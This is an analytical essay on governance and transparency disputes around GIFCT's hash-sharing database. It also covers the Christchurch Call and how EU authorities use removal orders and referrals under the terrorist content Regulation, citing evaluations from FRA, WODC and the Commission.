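A coalition had complained about GIFCT's governance before Windwehr and York did. In February 2020, 15 organisations, including EFF, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Syrian Archive, wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. GIFCT had invited applications for its new Independent Advisory Committee, and the groups declined to apply. In the letter, published in full by APC, a network of internet-rights groups, they said civil society members would be "window-dressing". They expected governments on the committee to push companies to remove more lawful speech. They also feared for their own independence, since some might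 depend on those governments for money or face surveillance by them.

On 30 July 2020, WITNESS and 14 other organisations repeated the refusal in a letter to Rasmussen, GIFCT's new director, saying that GIFCT had not sufficiently addressed their concerns. They attached their earlier letter. A few days or weeks later, Windwehr and York listed the absence of leading NGOs as another flaw in the committee.

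There is some tension in this argument, because a seat on the committee gives a government little formal power if the committee only advises and the companies decide. The February letter offers a better explanation: officials had already taken part directly in negotiations over GIFCT's future, while the companies barely consulted civil society. A government that can regulate a company can influence it without a vote.

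Fishman thought that staying off the committee was a mistake. The groups gave up the chance to question the companies regularly, but a seat would not have let them examine the database. GIFCT has said that governments and other organisations outside the tech industry have no access to it. The groups also got part of what they wanted without joining. They had asked for an independent assessment of GIFCT's risks to human rights, and BSR began one in December 2020. GIFCT paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control. It is not known whether the boycott helped bring about the assessment.

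Allison-Hope and colleagues concluded that a board of four founding companies was not sustainable. They recommended that GIFCT review in two years the merits of sharing decisions with groups outside the industry. In 2024, GIFCT changed its rules to create the two elected seats that Discord and Twitch now hold. GIFCT (2025) presented this as carrying out the recommendation to expand the board beyond its founders, but both new members are also companies.

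The advisory committee now has more safeguards than the critics expected. Governments must be a minority and belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to internet freedom, and the chair must come from outside government. GIFCT's governance page lists six governments (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand), as well as the EU and a UN counterterrorism body. Nine of the ten civil society members sit as individuals, so they do not formally represent any of the groups that stayed away. These rules limit governments' influence on the committee, but the argument that industry holds the real power is about as strong as it was in 2020.

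### Who can look inside

In the February letter, the groups also asked for an independent audit of the content behind the hashes. Because the database holds only hashes, they wanted GIFCT or its members to keep a continually updated repository of the original images and videos. According to Just Security, the companies claimed that European privacy law might forbid this.

Tech Against Terrorism's reply casts some doubt on that explanation. Its planned platform would archive the material itself while complying with the same privacy law. An academic board would verify entries, researchers and civil society groups would see both the content and what companies did with it, and users could appeal against wrongful inclusion. These were only plans, and Tech Against Terrorism, which describes itself as a key partner of GIFCT, was promoting its own product. The proposal did not open GIFCT's database,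 but Tech Against Terrorism evidently thought a database of this kind could be open to inspection.

Independent auditors and researchers still cannot examine the entries in GIFCT's database, because only GIFCT and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access. These rules also keep governments out, which is a reason for some caution about loosening them. Before the launch, a tech executive predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once they heard of a central database of terrorist images. But GIFCT could admit a few auditors under contract without admitting officials.

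The nearest thing to an outside examination of the database was a 2024 review led by START, an American research consortium on terrorism. Its researchers held sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organisations, then wrote a report on the inclusion criteria, how members use the database and how well it works. GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement the recommendations during 2025. GIFCT's account mentions no inspection of the hashed content, so the review was not the audit that the groups had asked for.

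GIFCT's annual reports have become more detailed, but outsiders cannot check them. According to the 2024 report, the 408,000 items were an increase of 38,000 over 2023, but the 2023 report gave a total of about 390,000, which would make the increase 18,000. In 2025 the database grew by about 123,500 hashes while the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. Members may have added altered copies of known items, or new items may have replaced deleted ones. The database chapters in the last two reports also omit how many matches members found, how many posts they removed as a result and how many they later restored, which are the figures that would test York's argument most directly.

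An audit will also get harder with time. Companies delete removed content after a set period to comply with privacy law. A member may then withdraw the hash, but GIFCT does not require it to. Some hashes may therefore outlast every copy the contributing company held, and then even that company could not check whether it had labelled the item correctly.

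## Government pressure: the Christchurch Call and the EU Regulation

Companies built the shared hash database themselves, but governments later asked them to expand it. The request appears in the Christchurch Call, which 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies had joined by its launch. Unlike the Call, the EU Regulation is legally binding on companies. York warned about the Regulation while it was still a proposal, then criticised the Call as soon as it appeared.

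### What the Call asks for

The Spinoff's *The Christchurch call* (2019) reproduces the full text of the Call, in which governments commit to countering the causes of terrorism through education, media literacy and "the fight against inequality". They also promise to enforce their existing laws and to "consider appropriate action" against the use of online services to spread terrorist and violent extremist content. This could mean helping small companies, developing industry standards or passing new regulations.

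The companies' commitments are more concrete. They promise measures to prevent people from uploading such content, and its "immediate and permanent removal" if it gets through. The text suggests shared hash databases as one way to do this and names GIFCT as a body to invest in. The companies also promise to explain their rules, report regularly on what they remove, act against the risks of livestreaming and review whether their algorithms steer users towards extremist material. Users should be able to appeal against both removals and refused uploads. The promise of permanent removal allows for police work and these appeals, but the text does not mention preserving human rights documentation.

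York published her assessment for EFF within a day of the launch. She called the governments' commitment to inclusive societies "a refreshing departure from the usual", and welcomed the promises of transparency and appeals, which matched the Santa Clara Principles. She was less happy with the vague reference to industry standards and voluntary frameworks. The hash database was already such a framework, and York thought these frameworks had too often become opaque and harmed free expression.

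York also complained that the Call did not exempt core internet infrastructure, such as internet service providers. New Zealand's government had told civil society groups that it was aiming at social media, but the country's internet providers had blocked sites like 8chan after the attack without a court order. Her objection is only partly right, because the companies' promise to stop the spread of content covers only "social media and similar content-sharing services". But the governments' promise to consider action refers to "online services" in general, and any new regulation would presumably follow from that promise.

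York criticised upload filters most harshly, calling them "inherently inconsistent with fundamental freedoms". This is too sweeping, because recognising a copy of a killer's livestream, as Facebook did after Christchurch, is very different from using a classifier to interpret a new video. Her objection is stronger when applied to classifiers, or to the blocking of journalists and investigators who post a copy for good reasons, because nobody else ever sees what a filter has blocked.

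York's worry about definitions is harder to answer, because the Call doesn't define terrorism and each signatory can apply its own definition. Companies used blunt measures to decide what counted as terrorism, and some governments that had joined the Call, including Jordan and Spain, had used anti-terror measures to silence speech.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that works on internet policy, shared the worries about definitions and uploads but read the Call more favourably. In *The Christchurch Call* (2019), it welcomed "the vast majority" of the text and thought that some of the companies' promises might even improve the protection of free expression. It accepted that Paris was the wrong place to negotiate a definition of terrorism, but thought the signatories could at least have warned against misusing the word. It also noted that Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and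 Twitter had published nine joint actions alongside the Call without mentioning human rights. The Call mentioned them repeatedly, but had no system for monitoring whether anyone kept their promises.

### Civil society's place in the Call

New Zealand invited civil society groups to a meeting in Paris on 14 May 2019, the day before the launch of the Christchurch Call. York objected that the invitation came late and that the meeting fell during Ramadan, though she gave Ardern credit for spending several hours with the groups. According to Global Partners Digital, a few governments and large companies had drafted the text in private, and few groups could take part properly at such short notice.

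In September 2019 EFF joined the Call's advisory committee. It thanked New Zealand for including more groups, but said that some of the governments and companies involved wanted to rid the internet of terrorist content "regardless of the human cost". Five months later EFF refused to apply for GIFCT's committee. The two decisions can be reconciled because EFF would have sat beside governments on GIFCT's committee, whereas the Call's advisory network is a civil society body.

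Anjum Rahman, then one of the network's three co-chairs, thought the Call was civil society's best chance to influence regulation and monitor GIFCT. But in *A year on, the Christchurch Call must go beyond ‘don’t livestream mass murder’*, Rahman (2020) also wrote that the network had no funding, that its members donated their time, and that there was little policing of governments that broke their human rights commitments.

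Since 2024 a nongovernmental foundation has coordinated the Call. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the foundation's rules should give the advisory network a formal role, because civil society is otherwise easy to ignore. It is unclear whether EFF still takes part.

### The 2018 proposal and the 2021 law

The European Commission published its proposal for the Regulation on 12 September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack. In January 2019, also before the attack, WITNESS quoted York as warning that making companies take rapid decisions to avoid penalties would "undoubtedly result in censorship of legitimate speech". EFF, Amnesty International, Syrian Archive and others signed the accompanying letter to a committee of the European Parliament.

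In a separate statement, EFF called the one-hour rule "absurd". It described the rule as a duty to respond to "reports of terrorist speech" within an hour, which sounds as if any user's complaint would trigger the deadline. Only an order from a national authority would do so, as EFF (2021) later explained.

The EU's case for a binding law begins with the fact that companies can ignore requests for voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) describes the Regulation as a common legal framework for protecting people from terrorist material. In 2026 the Commission listed propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and broadcasting attacks among terrorists' uses of the internet.

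A better argument for removal orders draws on the objection Cope, York and Gillula raised to informal government pressure. A removal order at least comes from an identifiable authority that has to apply a legal definition, and a company or user can challenge it in court.

The European Parliament and the member states changed the proposal considerably before it became law.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 law |
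|---|---|---|
| Deadline after an order | One hour | One hour, unless technical or operational reasons prevent it |
| Terrorist content | Includes material that "promotes the activities of a terrorist group" | Tied to offences in the EU's 2017 counterterrorism directive |
| Prevention | Duty of care and proactive measures for all platforms | Specific measures for platforms "exposed" to terrorist content, but authorities cannot impose upload filters |
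| Court approval before an order | Not guaranteed | Not required |

The law also protects material that people share for journalistic, educational, artistic or research purposes. EFF credited civil society groups and sympathetic members of the European Parliament with many of these improvements, and considered the rule on upload filters the most important.

EFF still wanted Parliament to reject the deal. In March 2021 it was one of 61 organisations that signed a coalition letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021). The signatories argued that the short deadline would encourage companies to use upload filters, that orders lacked independent judicial oversight, and that one country could order deletions anywhere in the EU. The member states' governments had already approved the text on 16 March, according to Wahl's *Terrorist Content Online* (2021). It became law the following month.

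The argument about the deadline is weaker than it sounds, because a removal order already identifies the content. The company needs somebody on call to delete it, and a filter cannot replace that person. York's warning about rapid decisions also applies better to the proposal's duty of care than to removal orders, because the authority issuing an order has already made the decision.

Another part of the law creates pressure to filter. If a company has received two removal orders within twelve months, an authority can designate it as exposed to terrorist content and require it to take its own measures against that content. Authorities cannot make the company install an upload filter, but it may well choose one to avoid further orders.

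### How authorities use removal orders

Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to the Commission's November 2026 evaluation, which The Brussels Times summarises in *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). This is about 85 orders a month for the whole EU. Facebook alone has removed millions of items in a single quarter, so the orders directly account for only a tiny share of removals.

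Some countries use the power far more than others. Germany issued 727 orders in 2024 and 2025 and the Netherlands about 330, which together would be nearly two-thirds of the EU's total. Ireland issued its first in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

The Dutch authority seems careful. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, describes staff searching for content by hand. Several reviewers normally assess each item and consider freedom of expression. About three-quarters of the flagged content never leads to an order, either because it does not clearly meet the legal definition or because it is already gone. The evaluation found no sign that the authority systematically removed lawful content, but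 it relied on documents, workshops and 28 interviews. Nobody had appealed against an order, so no judge had checked the authority's decisions.

At the Commission's request, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined how the Regulation affects people's rights across the EU. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) draws on interviews with 62 experts from authorities, companies, civil society and universities. The experts are not a representative sample, and many authorities had little experience with the law. FRA found that authorities generally knew the risks and tried to target only clear cases. As far as anyone can tell, the orders themselves have not produced the censorship that York predicted.

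The law's definition still causes trouble because it includes the glorification of terrorist acts as a form of incitement, which interviewees found hard to separate from radical but lawful opinions. The narrower definition was a major improvement, as EFF had said, but it kept this clause, which was the vaguest part.

No one had challenged an order in court by the time of FRA's research. FRA gives several reasons to doubt that this means the orders were all justified. A post about current events loses its relevance long before a court rules, some users never learn why a post disappeared, and others would have to sue in a foreign country. In 2025, Germany sent 203 of its 245 orders to providers outside the country, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). The authority in a provider's home country can review an order from another member state, but FRA saw a risk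 that it would simply trust the issuing authority.

The Commission concluded that the rules had proved effective against online terrorism and extremism, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). Its main figure, based on data up to April 2025, is that companies took content down in 92% of cases after an order. This shows that companies usually obey, but not that the orders were right or that less terrorist material is online.

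The Dutch evaluators were more cautious, because nobody had measured how much terrorist content existed before the law and some of it moves to other platforms or into encrypted channels that the Regulation does not cover. This movement partly supports York's 2019 warning that takedowns drive content underground, though it does not show that attackers then become harder to identify. The Dutch authority consults the police before issuing an order, to avoid disrupting an investigation.

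Those consultations, the legal assessment and the paperwork all take time. According to WODC, the main delay comes before the authority issues the order, while the content is still online. A one-hour deadline clearly makes sense for a livestreamed attack, but the case for it is much weaker for an old propaganda video that stayed online while several officials reviewed it. Some of FRA's interviewees also doubted that all content was equally urgent.

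### Referrals and pressure without orders

Authorities also sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, about 56 for every removal order. A referral asks a company to check content against its own rules, and the company may refuse. But it knows that an order could follow and two orders could lead to designation. FRA's interviewees thought this might lead some companies to remove content without properly assessing it.

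Referrals lack the safeguards that the Regulation attaches to orders, and governments do not have to include them in their annual reports. A drop in reported orders can therefore easily be mistaken for a drop in government pressure. In Germany, orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because companies were removing more content after a referral, before an order became necessary, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026).

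There is no public error rate for referrals, but if even 2% of them concerned lawful posts and companies removed those posts, 3,800 lawful posts would come down, more than the total number of removal orders. Some of these posts might break a company's rules anyway, but a government would still have prompted the removal of speech it could not ban. Cope, York and Gillula made a very similar complaint in 2017, and referrals provide stronger evidence than removal orders for York's claim about government pressure.

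The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only orders, and its evaluators suggested that the government consider referrals too. They also suggested exploring whether the authority could act against "borderline" content, which is extremist but does not meet the legal definition of terrorist content. Either change would make the Dutch system faster or broader, but would also weaken the restraint that makes it reassuring.

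### Who is most at risk

According to FRA, the vast majority of removal orders concern jihadist content. This partly reflects the main terrorist threat in the EU, but interviewees thought that authorities and companies paid too little attention to right-wing terrorist content. FRA also found that Muslims and Arabic speakers are more likely to lose lawful posts, because the definition of terrorist content is unclear, some languages and political topics are hard to assess, and platforms rely on automated tools without enough human review. Some people may stop posting for fear of attracting police attention or losing their accounts.

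York and Windwehr had made a similar argument about the hash database in 2020, and an official EU agency now reports the same risk. But FRA's evidence consists of experts' experience, and it does not show how many people lost posts or isolate the effect of the Regulation. Syrian channels were already disappearing from YouTube in 2017, five years before the law applied, and FRA attributes the growing use of automated moderation only partly to regulation. Measuring the law's effect would require comparing wrongful removals before and after 2022, and companies have not published the figures needed to do this.

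In February 2026 the European Commission said it would consider revising the Regulation after its evaluation. FRA has suggested letting companies contest a doubtful order before they remove the content, and requiring them to tell users why content was removed even if the users don't ask. It also wants governments to report their referrals. In 2017 York and her co-authors had asked companies for statistics on government takedown requests. Publishing the referrals would finally let outsiders count the requests that never become orders.
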